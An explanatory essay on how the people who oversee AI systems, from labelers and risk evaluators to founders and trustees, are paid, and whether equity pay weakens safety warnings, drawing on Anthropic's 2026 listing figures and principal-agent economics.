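# When the humans overseeing AI are paid from the revenue it generates

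## Who oversees AI systems, and how each group is paid

An overseer is a person whose judgement should catch or stop harmful behaviour by an AI system, or reckless decisions by the company that makes it. Four groups do most of the oversight. Labelers rate the answers a model learns from. Red-teamers and risk evaluators look for dangerous flaws before and after release. Company leaders decide what to build and sell. Directors and trustees can overrule or replace those leaders.

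Most people who oversee AI systems get their income, directly or through shares, from the sale of the systems they check. An evaluator who delays a profitable model may make herself and all her colleagues poorer. This is a conflict of interest, but it isn't misconduct, and many people with such a conflict still judge honestly. The strength of the conflict depends a good deal on the form of pay.

Economists treat such conflicts as cases of the principal-agent problem, which arises when one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ and whose work is hard to check. For example, a couple buying a house might hire an inspector to look for damp and bad wiring. They cannot see under the floorboards or tell how long he spent in the attic. If he is paid only when the sale goes through, reporting a rotten beam would protect the buyers but could cost him the fee. He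 may report it anyway, but the buyers would be wise to ask for a fee that doesn't depend on the sale.

The textbook remedy is to give the agent a stake in the result the principal wants, which is one reason companies pay staff in shares. This is harder with AI overseers because they have more than one principal. Shareholders want the company to be worth more, while the public wants to avoid harm, including harm the company would never have to pay for. Shares bring an overseer's interests closer to those of shareholders, but closer to the public's only to the extent that an unsafe product lowers the share price. Much of the disagreement about paying overseers in shares is about the size of that effect.

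### Forms of pay

A salary is a fixed sum for a period of work, and a piece rate is a fixed sum for each finished task. A worker paid either way earns the same next month whether the company's value doubles or halves, as long as the company survives and keeps her on.

Equity is pay in the form of company shares or rights to them. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise of one share, which the company delivers once the employee has met stated conditions. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price, even if the market price is higher. Someone with an option at $10 can pay $10 for a share that trades at $50. If the share trades at $8, she can choose not to buy and loses nothing.

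Employees own the equity they were promised once it vests, which usually happens over time. A grant might vest in quarterly portions over four years, and an employee who resigns halfway through forfeits the rest. Private companies often also require that the company be sold or list its shares on a stock exchange before the equity vests. Vesting therefore gives employees a financial reason to stay, in addition to their interest in a higher share price. An evaluator considering resigning in protest has to weigh the unvested equity she would forfeit.

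The values of RSUs and options change differently when the share price rises or falls. The table below shows those values at three share prices: $97.17, which was the closing price on the first day of public trading for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and 10% above and below it. Anthropic's employees held options at an average exercise price of $2.91, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). The option with an exercise price of $97.17 is a hypothetical new grant. Each option's value is what the holder would gain by exercising it that day.

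| Form of pay | Price falls 10% ($87.45) | Price stays at $97.17 | Price rises 10% ($106.89) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 of salary | $100.00 | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| One RSU | $87.45 | $97.17 | $106.89 |
| One option at $2.91 | $84.54 | $94.26 | $103.98 |
| One option at $97.17 | $0 | $0 | $9.72 |

An old option with a very low exercise price gains and loses value almost exactly as a share does. A newly granted option gives its holder the gains but none of the losses, so the holder has more reason to take risks than someone with an RSU.

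Employers can also change when employees are paid and whether they keep the money. Deferred pay is earned now and received later, often on conditions. In a clawback, the employer recovers pay it has already delivered or cancels pay it still owes, typically after misconduct or a misstatement of results. Inside debt is the pensions and deferred cash that a firm owes its own managers. Managers may lose this money if the firm fails but gain little from it if the firm booms, so those who are owed a lot have a strong reason to avoid a collapse.

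### From AI revenue to personal wealth

Anthropic shows most clearly how AI sales turn into private fortunes, because it had to disclose its finances to sell shares to the public. It filed its registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November.

The money comes first from customers, who paid Anthropic $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in the whole of 2025 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors estimate how much those sales will grow and use that to decide what a share is worth to them. In May and June, while the company was still private, they paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share, adjusted for a later share split (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). In November they paid $83 a share,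 and the company raised about $81 billion in the largest flotation on record.

Investors value a company mainly on its prospects, so its price moves on news long before its revenue changes. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, notes that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates from prediction markets that the company's value fell by about 4% as a result. He thinks it would have fallen further if traders hadn't already known that Anthropic's models had lost ground in quality to those of its rivals. If traders watch model quality that closely, a decision to hold back a model can cost shareholders money well before any customer leaves.

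The share price has also swung widely for reasons no employee controls. It went from $97.17 on the first day to a close of $88.91 on 20 November (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). It touched $73.85 the following week and closed at $106.45 on 30 November (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). With swings this large, the effect of any one safety decision on the price may be hard to detect, even for the person who made it.

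This wealth exists only on paper until staff sell their shares. Employees of a private company usually have to wait for their employer to arrange a sale, often a tender offer, in which investors buy staff shares at a set price. After a company lists, staff can sell on the exchange, though most companies restrict sales for some months. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* that Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and may sell another 35% after the company reports its results for 2026. Until then, the staff who test Anthropic's next models must keep at least 90% of their stock, and how well those models are received will help to set the price they eventually get.

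### Labelers

Labelers rate, rank or write AI outputs that developers use to train or test a model. They have no say in whether the model goes on sale, but together they shape how it behaves. Commonly, a labeler sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the original model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. If labelers tend to prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant right ones, the finished model will tend to sound confident.

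Labelers are usually paid an hourly or piece rate by a contracting firm that the AI company has hired. They seldom receive shares, so they have little reason to care about the AI company's share price. The pressure on their judgement comes from working terms that can reward speed over care.

### Red-teamers and risk evaluators

A red-teamer deliberately attacks or misuses a model, such as by trying to get it to explain how to make a weapon. A risk evaluator's findings help decide whether to train, release or withdraw a model. The same person often does both jobs. Some of these workers are freelancers who are paid a fee, or a bounty for each flaw they find, and some belong to outside institutes. Those employed by an AI company are generally paid like its engineers, with a salary and equity.

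It is harder to tell how much equity safety staff get, because the figures reporters have drawn from Anthropic's filing cover the whole workforce. By Cameron's count, employees held about 1.8 billion options and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. Fore values their holdings at $232 billion at the offer price of $83, an average of roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees.

That average is a poor guide to what a typical evaluator holds, since the earliest hires hold far more than anyone else. Cameron cites outside estimates that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million and about 600 have more than $100 million. If those are right, the median employee has about $10 million. The estimates come from a model, not payroll records, and some of the shares may belong to former employees, so the true figure for a current member of the safety staff could be much lower.

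Even so, the equity is worth far more than the salary. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic was advertising base pay of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade. An employee with $10 million in shares would lose $400,000, about a year of that base pay, if the price fell 4%, as in the fall Mowshowitz describes. Very few evaluators could move the price that far alone, but one whose finding delayed a major model might, and her colleagues would lose money too.

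### Company leaders

Founders and chief executives decide what to train, when to release it and how much money and computing power go to safety work. They also hire most of the other overseers and set their pay.

Anthropic is led by the siblings Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president. He received $18 million for 2025 and she received $16.4 million, mostly in stock and options (*Anthropic’s Amodei made US$18 million last year*, Reuters via BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Each had a salary of $654,167, which rose to $1.4 million in July 2026. The company also gave each of them about 1.4 million options and 2.4 million restricted stock units (RSUs) in February, and another 537,000 RSUs in July (Gerut, *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, 2026). At $97.17 a share, each sibling's RSUs are worth about $285 million. Now that the company has listed,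 the RSUs vest quarterly over several years, as long as the two stay.

Those grants, though large, add little more than 1% to what the Amodeis already own. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders held between 231 million and 244 million shares on 30 September, counting options and RSUs close to vesting. Each stake was worth between $22.5 billion and $23.7 billion at the closing price on 19 November, and between $24.7 billion and $26.0 billion at the close on 30 November. These values are slightly too high because the founders together took nearly $2 billion out of the flotation, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026).

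One of the seven is Chris Olah, who leads the company's research on interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model. He held about 243 million shares. A safety researcher can therefore have as large a stake in the company's success as its chief executive.

All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, though the pledges are not legally binding. A 10% fall in the share price from $97.17 would take about $2.3 billion off Dario Amodei's whole holding. If he honors his pledge, the same fall would take about $470 million off the fifth he means to keep, which is still more than 300 times his new salary. A founder who cares how much the charities receive would also care about the price of the stock he gives away. The pledges do not affect the founders' voting control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a single special share,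 with no claim on profits, gives them jointly 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and they would keep that share after donating all their other stock.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private and plans to list in 2027, so outsiders know less about its pay. Its president, Greg Brockman, disclosed his stake in the spring of 2026 when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Newsday (2026) reported that the stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had put in none of his own money. The stake was about 3.5% of OpenAI, which was valued at $852 billion at the time.

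Unlike these other leaders, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had no equity in his company as of October 2026. He discussed this with *Vanity Fair* and said the company's mission would come before its share price; if the price dropped, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). He said this a year before a listing, when the commitment was easy to make. Having no shares gives him less to lose from a delayed release, but he still has to raise money from investors who would lose by it, and he works alongside a president with almost $30 billion at stake.

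Musk's own pay depends far more directly on value. His rocket company, SpaceX, also owns the AI developer xAI. In the months before SpaceX went public in June 2026, it granted him 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards. Both require the company to reach set market values, but one also requires a human colony on Mars and the other requires data centres in space. Gerut estimates that the awards could be worth $650 billion to $700 billion if he meets the goals.

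The design of a stock award matters as much as its size. An RSU at Anthropic loses a tenth of its value when the share price falls by a tenth. An award with a market-value milestone pays nothing until the company reaches that value, so a small shortfall can cost the holder the entire award. The closer the company gets to a milestone, the more its leader stands to lose from a recall or a postponed launch. A Mars milestone may put the full award a long way off, which weakens the incentive in any given year, but the leader still has a financial reason to avoid recalls and delays.

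### Directors and trustees

Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive and approve the company's largest decisions. Listed companies commonly pay their outside directors in a mix of cash and shares. Executives who also sit on the board have their own holdings in the company. Dario and Daniela Amodei, for example, are both directors of Anthropic, and Daniela chairs the board.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects a majority of the board and whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company. When the economist Ben Bernanke joined in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) stated that the trustees hold no equity in it. Unlike the founders and staff, a trustee without equity does not gain or lose money when the share price changes.

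OpenAI is controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which also owns a large part of the business. At the end of 2025 the foundation held about $140 billion in OpenAI equity and a further $27 billion in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Even a foundation director who owns no shares runs a charity whose resources depend on the company's value. She cannot keep the money herself, but if she believes in the charity's work, she has an unselfish reason to want that value to rise, and she may find this motive harder to notice in herself than greed.

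### Four answers to the conflict

Companies could pay risk evaluators entirely in cash, so that they lose no money if their findings delay a model. They could let overseers hold shares like everyone else, on the view that a stake in the company will make them care about its long-term survival and give them standing among their colleagues. They could also grant shares on different terms, for example by making holders wait years to sell or by taking the pay back if serious harm comes to light. Or they could give oversight to people whose income does not depend on the company's success.

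## The case for paying risk evaluators in cash

In *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, Adam Scholl (2024) argues that the people responsible for warning about a new model stand to lose a great deal of money if they do so, because AI companies pay nearly all their staff partly in equity. He writes that companies could end this conflict simply by paying those people in cash.

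The argument rests on few assumptions. Scholl suspects that making AI safe is hard, but he thinks companies would have to get basics like evaluators' pay right even if it turned out to be easy. Much AI safety research is a search for methods that nobody has yet made to work, but this proposal needs no scientific advance because every company already knows how to pay a salary.

The case for paying evaluators in cash is strongest when the evidence about a model is unclear. Evaluators often have to decide whether a worrying result points to a real danger or a quirk of the test, and owning shares in the company can sway a close decision even if the evaluator is honest. If a test proved that a model would help someone build a weapon, few evaluators would bury the result to protect their shares, but such clear results are less common.

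### How much a warning costs

A simple formula gives the size of the conflict:

expected personal loss = value of holding × chance that the warning changes the decision × resulting fall in share value

Suppose an evaluator with $2 million in company shares finds a flaw in a model that is about to go on sale. She thinks her report has a 30% chance of persuading the company to delay the release, and that a delay would cut the share price by 20%. A delay would therefore cost her $400,000, so her expected loss from reporting the flaw is 30% of that, or $120,000, which is roughly four months of a senior engineer's base pay at Anthropic.

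A 20% fall would be severe for a single delay. With the 4% fall Mowshowitz estimated after Anthropic's slower quarter, her expected loss would be $24,000.

The evaluator's loss from giving a warning is the difference between what her shares would be worth if she warned and what they would be worth, on average, if she stayed silent. Suppose that releasing the flawed model has a one in ten chance of causing a scandal that halves the share price. Staying silent would then lower the expected price by 5%, so the warning costs her only 15% rather than 20%, and her expected loss drops to $90,000. If the flaw would hurt shareholders more than the delay would, she gains by warning. Being paid in shares therefore discourages warnings most when the harm would fall on outsiders or come to light only after she has sold.

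Giving evaluators more power worsens their conflict of interest. If the company promised to delay any model she reported as unsafe, the 30% would become 100% and her expected loss would be $400,000. One reply to Scholl's post describes a similar arrangement as the ideal, in which the evaluator estimates the risk objectively and the company takes actions it chose in advance. Another commenter objected that colleagues may respect a warning more if it costs the evaluator money, but still favored cash.

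The table below applies the same 20% fall to people with different holdings and influence. The founder's stake, about $20 billion at the offer price, comes from CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026). The other holdings and all the chances are hypothetical.

| Person | Holding | Chance of changing the decision | Expected personal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer with no role in release decisions | $10 million | 1% | $20,000 |
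| Risk evaluator | $2 million | 30% | $120,000 |
| Founder with the final say | $20 billion | 100% | $4 billion |
| Trustee with no shares | $0 | 50% | $0 |

The engineer is five times as rich as the evaluator but has a sixth as much at stake, because the engineer has little influence over the decision. The founder has 10,000 times the evaluator's holding and more than three times her influence, so his expected loss is about 33,000 times hers. Even if he counts only the fifth of his stock that he hasn't pledged to give away, he would lose $800 million.

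The conflict is therefore largest for people who have both wealth and authority, and at Anthropic those people are the founders. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have authority but no shares. However, Mowshowitz concludes from the company's filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees, most of whom also own shares, side with them.

The formula ranks conflicts by dollars, which is a rough guide to how people will behave. A founder who loses $4 billion still has $16 billion and can live as he did before, while an evaluator who loses $400,000 might be losing the deposit on a house.

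### Deliberate silence and sincere bias

Some evaluators might believe that a model is dangerous, work out what a warning would cost them, and say nothing. A company can deter this silence as it deters other misconduct, by keeping records of test results and dismissing people who hide them.

An evaluator who is trying to be honest can do as much damage. Suppose a dangerous model has an 80% chance of failing a certain test each time she runs it. If she always accepts the first result, she will miss the danger 20% of the time. But suppose she expects the model to pass. She accepts any pass, but when the model fails, she reasonably suspects a fault in the test, runs it again and accepts the second result. The model now has to fail twice before she reports a problem, which happens 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so she misses the danger 36% of the time.

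Asking the evaluator whether her shares had affected her work would do little good. She could truthfully answer that she never thought about them, even if they had made her quicker to doubt a failed test than a passed one. Punishment can't deter a mistake she doesn't know she is making. The company could set rules for repeating tests before the testing starts, or it could remove her financial stake. How much removing the stake would help depends on how strongly money biases sincere judgement, which researchers have tested in experiments with auditors and other professionals.

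Paying evaluators in cash would leave other sources of bias in place. An evaluator's friends may have built the model she is testing, and she probably wants her manager to think well of her. These pressures may well bias her more than shares do. They are also much harder to remove, because a company has far less control over its staff's friendships than over their pay contracts.

### When one task crowds out another

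So far we have assumed that the evaluator has already found the flaw, but pay can also affect how hard she looks for one. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain how rewarding one part of a job can harm another. They begin with teachers who are paid according to their pupils' test scores. These teachers have a reason to work harder, but also to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and anything else the tests don't cover. Critics of such schemes argued that a fixed salary would be better, and Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out conditions under which the critics are right.

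In their model, a worker spends *m* hours on a task that her employer can measure and *u* hours on one that it can't. The employer pays her a fixed salary plus a bonus of *b* for each unit of measured output, which depends only on *m*. The burden of her effort is *C*(*m* + *u*), so an hour of either task is equally tiring. Only the measured task earns her a bonus, so if *b* is above zero, however small, she does best to set *u* to zero.

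With no bonus, however, she is willing to divide her time as her employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like working up to a point, say 40 hours a week, and will do that much for a fixed salary. Within those 40 hours, she doesn't mind which task she works on. A bonus might get 50 hours out of her, but she would spend all 50 on the measured task. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to offer no bonus. Earlier models had explained weak bonuses mainly by workers' dislike of uncertain pay, but this result holds even for a worker who doesn't mind uncertainty.

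The result is so stark because the model assumes that the second task can't be measured at all and that hours on the two tasks are perfect substitutes. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes the more usual case, in which the employer can measure the second task, but only poorly. The employer can then offer some bonus for both tasks, but the worse that measure is, the weaker both bonuses should be.

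An AI company can easily measure the work of getting a model released by the release date and the sales figures that soon follow, but the work of looking for reasons not to release it is much harder to measure. When an evaluator reports that she found nothing dangerous, her manager can't easily tell whether the model is safe or she stopped looking too soon.

Holmström gives a similar example from the oil industry. Before the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico, BP had encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive. Successful exploration is easy to measure, whereas a short delay in repairing a backup system may seem to carry almost no risk, so people under pressure are tempted to accept the delay. Holmström thinks this pressure was probably one of several causes of the spill.

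Shares affect an evaluator's daily effort much less than a bonus affects a teacher's, because the teacher's bonus depends on her own pupils. If an evaluator with $2 million in shares stays late to help finish a model, and this raises the share price by a thousandth of one percent, she makes $20. Promotions and bonuses that depend on successful launches probably have far more influence on how she spends her week. Shares matter most when a single finding could stop a release, because a few days of her work might then move the price by several percent. The multitask model therefore supports cash pay less directly than it first seems to, and gives companies at least as much reason to stop rewarding evaluators for launches.

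Holmström describes two ways to get more effort on a task that is hard to measure. The employer can reward the task itself, using whatever measure it has, or it can weaken the rewards for competing tasks. One reader of Scholl's post proposed an extreme form of direct reward: pay evaluators nothing until they can prove they were right, then give them a huge prize. Another replied that this would exclude good evaluators who had no other income, and that those who took the job could be influenced by anyone who offered them money. Some of the most valuable warnings would also go unrewarded, because if the company withdraws a model in time, nobody may ever prove that it would have caused a disaster.

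Paying risk evaluators in cash weakens their financial incentive to favor a release, but it doesn't give them one to search hard for flaws. In the model, an evaluator searches hard because she likes the work up to a point and is willing to follow instructions. A company that pays its evaluators in cash must therefore hire people who care about getting the answer right.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer dividing many tasks between two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other the rest, with weak incentives. An AI company could apply this by giving shares to the engineers who build models and cash to the people who test them. However, the result assumes that the employer can separate the tasks. A factory worker can always work faster by taking less care. Similarly, the engineers who train a model make many choices that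 affect its safety, and they would still have shares.

### Cost

New companies often pay in shares because they are short of cash, but the leading AI companies can afford to pay a small group entirely in cash. A commenter on Scholl's post estimated in 2024 that the large companies paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash for 1,000 people would cost almost $600 million a year. Another commenter pointed out that only a small fraction of staff work on evaluations. For 100 evaluators, the cost would be about $57 million a year.

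Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, or about $61 million every eight hours. Evaluators' pay may have risen several times over since 2024, but paying it in cash would still cost little compared with that revenue. A company with less cash could sell investors the shares it would have given its evaluators and pay the evaluators with the proceeds. Existing shareholders would be diluted by the same amount either way.

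Recruitment is a more serious problem. An Anthropic share was worth 65% more at the close of its first day of trading than investors had paid for it in May and June 2026. An evaluator who took $500,000 in cash instead of shares that spring would have missed a paper gain of about $325,000. If researchers expect gains like that, many will prefer building models to testing them. The company could offer evaluators extra cash to compensate, but nobody knows in advance how much would be enough. In a year when the share price fell, evaluators would earn more than colleagues paid in shares.

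### Shares that evaluators already own

Paying evaluators in cash doesn't remove the shares they already own. An evaluator who switches to a cash salary but keeps her $2 million in stock still has an expected loss of $120,000. She would have to sell the stock to remove the conflict, so Anthropic would have to relax its limits on staff share sales for evaluators or buy their shares itself. If 100 evaluators held an average of $10 million in stock, buying all their shares would cost $1 billion, less than 1% of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic had on hand in October.

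The company could not afford to make the founders a similar offer. Their seven stakes were worth about $140 billion at the offer price, more than all the money the company had before it listed. They could sell gradually on the stock exchange, but they would keep a large conflict of interest until they finished.

An evaluator paid in cash could still buy the company's shares on the Nasdaq, so the policy would have to forbid her to own them. Holmstrom and Milgrom offer some support for such a rule. They found that employers should restrict outside activities most when performance at work is hard to measure, and they assumed that a complete ban is easier to enforce than a limit. The ban should also cover rivals' shares, because an evaluator who owned those might profit from a false alarm.

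### Who counts as an evaluator

One commenter on Scholl's post named company leaders, safety staff and red-teamers as the most obvious people to include. Another would have preferred that no technical or policy employee held equity, but doubted that the companies could afford it.

A narrow definition of "risk evaluator" is cheaper but easier to get around. Suppose a company pays its testers in cash, but a manager with $10 million in shares summarizes their findings for the chief executive. The manager can soften the summary, so the conflict of interest has only moved from the testers to her. A better rule would cover anyone who has a substantial chance of changing a release decision, including those who write, approve or can edit the risk assessment. The company would have to list these people before each release, which takes some work, but it should know who they are anyway. Banking regulators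 have had to make a similar decision about which risk staff to cover.

No definition of "risk evaluator" will cover everyone who might discover a risk. An engineer may notice something alarming by accident, and her shares will give her a reason to ignore it. Her conflict of interest matters less if she can report what she saw to an evaluator who has no shares and whose job is to follow it up.

A firm boundary also makes it harder to move between engineering and evaluation. An engineer who became an evaluator would have to sell her shares, perhaps at a bad time and with a large tax bill. If she later went back to engineering, she would have missed years of share grants. Deterring these moves is a loss, because someone who has built models often knows where to look for their flaws. An evaluator who hopes to return to engineering may also hesitate to block a launch led by someone who could become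 her manager. A compulsory gap between the two jobs would reduce that conflict of interest but deter even more candidates.

### Dependence on the employer's survival

A cash salary also comes from AI sales, and it stops if the company fails. An evaluator whose finding could bankrupt her employer therefore has a conflict of interest even if she is paid only in cash. Such findings should be rare at the largest companies, because a company with $131 billion on hand can still pay salaries after its share price falls 20%.

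She has more reason to fear losing her job. Suppose a warning adds five percentage points to her chance of dismissal, she earns $850,000 a year in cash, and she would need a year to find similar work. Her expected loss is $42,500, about a third of the $120,000 in the earlier example. An evaluator with the same total pay, mostly in shares, would also face that loss, since dismissal would cost her her salary and unvested stock. Paying in cash therefore removes the loss from a falling share price but not the fear of dismissal. The company would have to reduce that fear in some other way, such as a fixed-term contract that only the board can end early.

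## The case for letting overseers hold shares

Economists first recommended share ownership to remedy a different conflict of interest, between a company's managers and its owners. The classic account, *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), compares a manager who owns his whole company with one who has sold part of it. If the sole owner spends a dollar of the company's money on a nicer office, he is a dollar poorer. Once he has sold 5% of the shares, the same dollar costs him only 95 cents, so he spends a little more freely, and more freely still as his stake shrinks. Jensen and Meckling thought lost effort was probably a bigger problem than lavish offices, because a manager with a small stake has less reason to work at finding new business.

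Suppose a company is worth $10 million under its sole owner, who wants to sell half. Buyers expect him to spend $1 million more of the company's money on himself once they share the cost, so they value the company at $9 million and pay him $4.5 million. He now has $4.5 million in cash and shares worth $4.5 million, so he bears the entire $1 million loss. He would therefore gain by convincing buyers that he won't spend the extra money, and Jensen and Meckling use this to explain why managers hire independent auditors.

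Even in the theory that best supports share ownership, managers hold the shares and other people, such as auditors, check their work. An AI company's leaders resemble the managers, but its risk evaluators are closer to the auditors. According to *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), Jensen's central idea was that conflicts of interest are costly and that different ways of organizing work suit different activities. That idea is consistent with paying managers in shares and evaluators in cash.

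*Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives* (Jensen and Murphy, 1990) estimated that a chief executive's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth, counting pay, options, shareholdings and the risk of dismissal. Most chief executives owned a trivial fraction of their companies. In *CEO Incentives* (1990), written for business readers, Jensen and Murphy recommended that they own substantially more.

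Hall and Liebman's *Are CEOs Really Paid Like Bureaucrats?* argued that people had drawn the wrong conclusion from the $3.25 figure. Using 15 years of data on the largest US firms, it found that chief executives' stock and options tied their wealth strongly to performance. Both findings can be right. If a $10 billion company loses a tenth of its value, a chief executive who loses $3.25 for every $1,000 shareholders lose is out $3.25 million, which is a tiny part of the shareholders' loss but a lot of money for one person.

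An AI overseer can own a tiny fraction of her company and still have a lot of money at stake. Each Anthropic founder owns about 1.4% of the company, by Lichtenberg's calculation, and so gains or loses $14 for every $1,000 change in its value. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion at its flotation, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), so an evaluator with $10 million in stock owns less than a thousandth of 1%. She loses less than $7 if she wastes $1 million of computing time, but $400,000 if she delays a model and the share price falls 4%. Her shares give her almost no reason to be thrifty, but a strong reason to care about the few decisions that move the price. Whether they make her a better overseer depends on whether the price falls when her company sells something dangerous.

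### Harm that shareholders don't pay for

Jensen and Meckling measure costs and benefits by their current market value, and they assume that outside shareholders care only about their own wealth. Those assumptions are reasonable in a study of managers' extravagance, but in a study of safety they would mean that harm counts only if shareholders expect to pay for it.

Shareholders do pay for some harm. If a model deletes a customer's files, the customer may leave, and others may hear about it. Pollution is a harder test because the victims are often strangers to the company. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as the legal penalties would explain, with no significant further loss from damage to their reputations. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational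 penalties for environmental violations*, replicated the result and found the same pattern in newer data.

Share value fell by an average of just 0.62%. Karpoff and colleagues also found that bigger fines went with bigger losses, while the type of harm made no difference. In their earlier work on fraud, by contrast, more than 90% of a company's losses came from damage to its reputation, because the victims were people the company did business with and needed to keep.

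A company can even profit from harm it knows about. By 1984, managers at DuPont knew that PFOA, a chemical they used to make Teflon, was toxic and built up in human blood. That year they learned that it had reached the water supplies of nearby communities. They could have stopped using it, or paid a fairly modest sum to reduce the pollution, but they doubled production instead.

Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, conclude that this was probably the best decision for DuPont's shareholders. The company didn't start paying large penalties until 2017, 33 years later. If invested at about 7% a year, $100 million in 1984 would have grown to $1 billion by then, so a $1 billion penalty was equivalent to only $100 million when the decision was made. Even managers who foresaw that penalty would have found it profitable to pollute if they put the chance of detection and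 punishment below 19%. Shapira and Zingales can't tell what chance the managers had in mind, but they doubt it was higher, because DuPont was penalized only after several unlikely events.

A DuPont manager with shares would therefore have had a financial reason to approve the pollution, even if she planned to keep the shares for life. One case can't show how often companies profit from harm, but Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because it had a reputation for long-term thinking and seemed unlikely to behave this way. They argue that concern for reputation works well against immediate, concentrated and certain harm, but badly when the harm is delayed, dispersed and uncertain.

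Only some of the harm AI can do is easily traced to the company that made it. A chatbot that insults customers will embarrass its maker within hours, but if criminals use a model to help them attack a hospital, the hospital may never find out which model they used. The argument for letting overseers hold shares is stronger in countries whose courts and regulators make AI companies pay for such harm, since investors would then have a reason to worry about it.

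Under any law, shares give overseers little extra reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so if a company worth $1.5 trillion caused $15 trillion of damage, they would bear at most a tenth of it. If AI killed everyone, an evaluator would die whether or not she owned stock, so owning it would give her no further reason to prevent that outcome, though it would give her a reason to accept some risk of it.

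### Whether colleagues believe a costly warning

Colleagues might take an evaluator's warning more seriously if she holds shares, even if the shares make her less willing to give one. An evaluator who gives up $400,000 by calling a model dangerous is probably quite sure of her evidence. Economists call such a warning a costly signal. An evaluator paid in cash loses less money by raising an alarm on weak evidence, so her colleagues might discount it.

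Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in a reply to Scholl's proposal for cash pay. He added that evaluators with ordinary pay packages would seem like normal employees, so engineers would feel some loyalty to them and be less likely to see them as a rival camp. He said these points were the strongest objection he knew of, but that he didn't necessarily endorse them. He concluded that AI companies should ideally pay risk evaluators in cash.

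A made-up example shows what a company would gain and lose. Suppose 20% of new models are seriously dangerous. An evaluator paid in cash warns about 90% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones. An evaluator with shares needs more convincing, so she warns about 60% of the dangerous models and only 3% of the safe ones. The table shows the results if each tests 1,000 models.

| Result | Evaluator with cash pay | Evaluator with shares |
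|---|---|---|
| Warnings about dangerous models | 180 | 120 |
| Warnings about safe models | 160 | 24 |
| Dangerous models missed | 20 | 80 |
| Chance that a warning is correct | 53% | 83% |
| Chance of danger when she gives no warning | 3% | 9% |

The shareholder's warnings are much more believable, but she misses 40% of the dangerous models instead of 10%. Her silence is also less reassuring.

If the company delays every model that draws a warning, the evaluator with cash pay stops 60 more dangerous releases and causes 136 more needless delays. That is worthwhile if a dangerous release does at least 2.3 times as much harm as a needless delay, which seems a low threshold for a serious danger.

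The shareholder does better if managers would ignore her colleague who is paid in cash. Suppose managers delay a model only when they think it is at least 70% likely to be dangerous. They would ignore all of the colleague's warnings and release all 200 dangerous models, whereas the shareholder would stop 120 of them. However, managers who release a model that is more likely than not to be dangerous must think a dangerous release would be less bad for them than a needless delay. They might be right if outsiders would bear most of the harm. But then the company needs different managers, or a law that changes their incentives, more than it needs evaluators with shares.

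The example also assumes that shares suppress false alarms far more than correct ones. If they suppressed both by a third, the shareholder would miss 40% of dangerous models and warn about 13% of safe ones. Her warnings would be correct 53% of the time, no better than her colleague's. Shares can make warnings more believable only if the evaluator can tell strong evidence from weak. If she can, she could instead state how confident she is, and managers could check over time whether her estimates were accurate.

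Greenblatt thought the case for equity would be fairly good if every evaluator were an incorruptible altruist, but he noticed that colleagues would be less impressed by a financial sacrifice from someone who doesn't care about money. The people whose sacrifice would impress them most are also the most likely to keep quiet.

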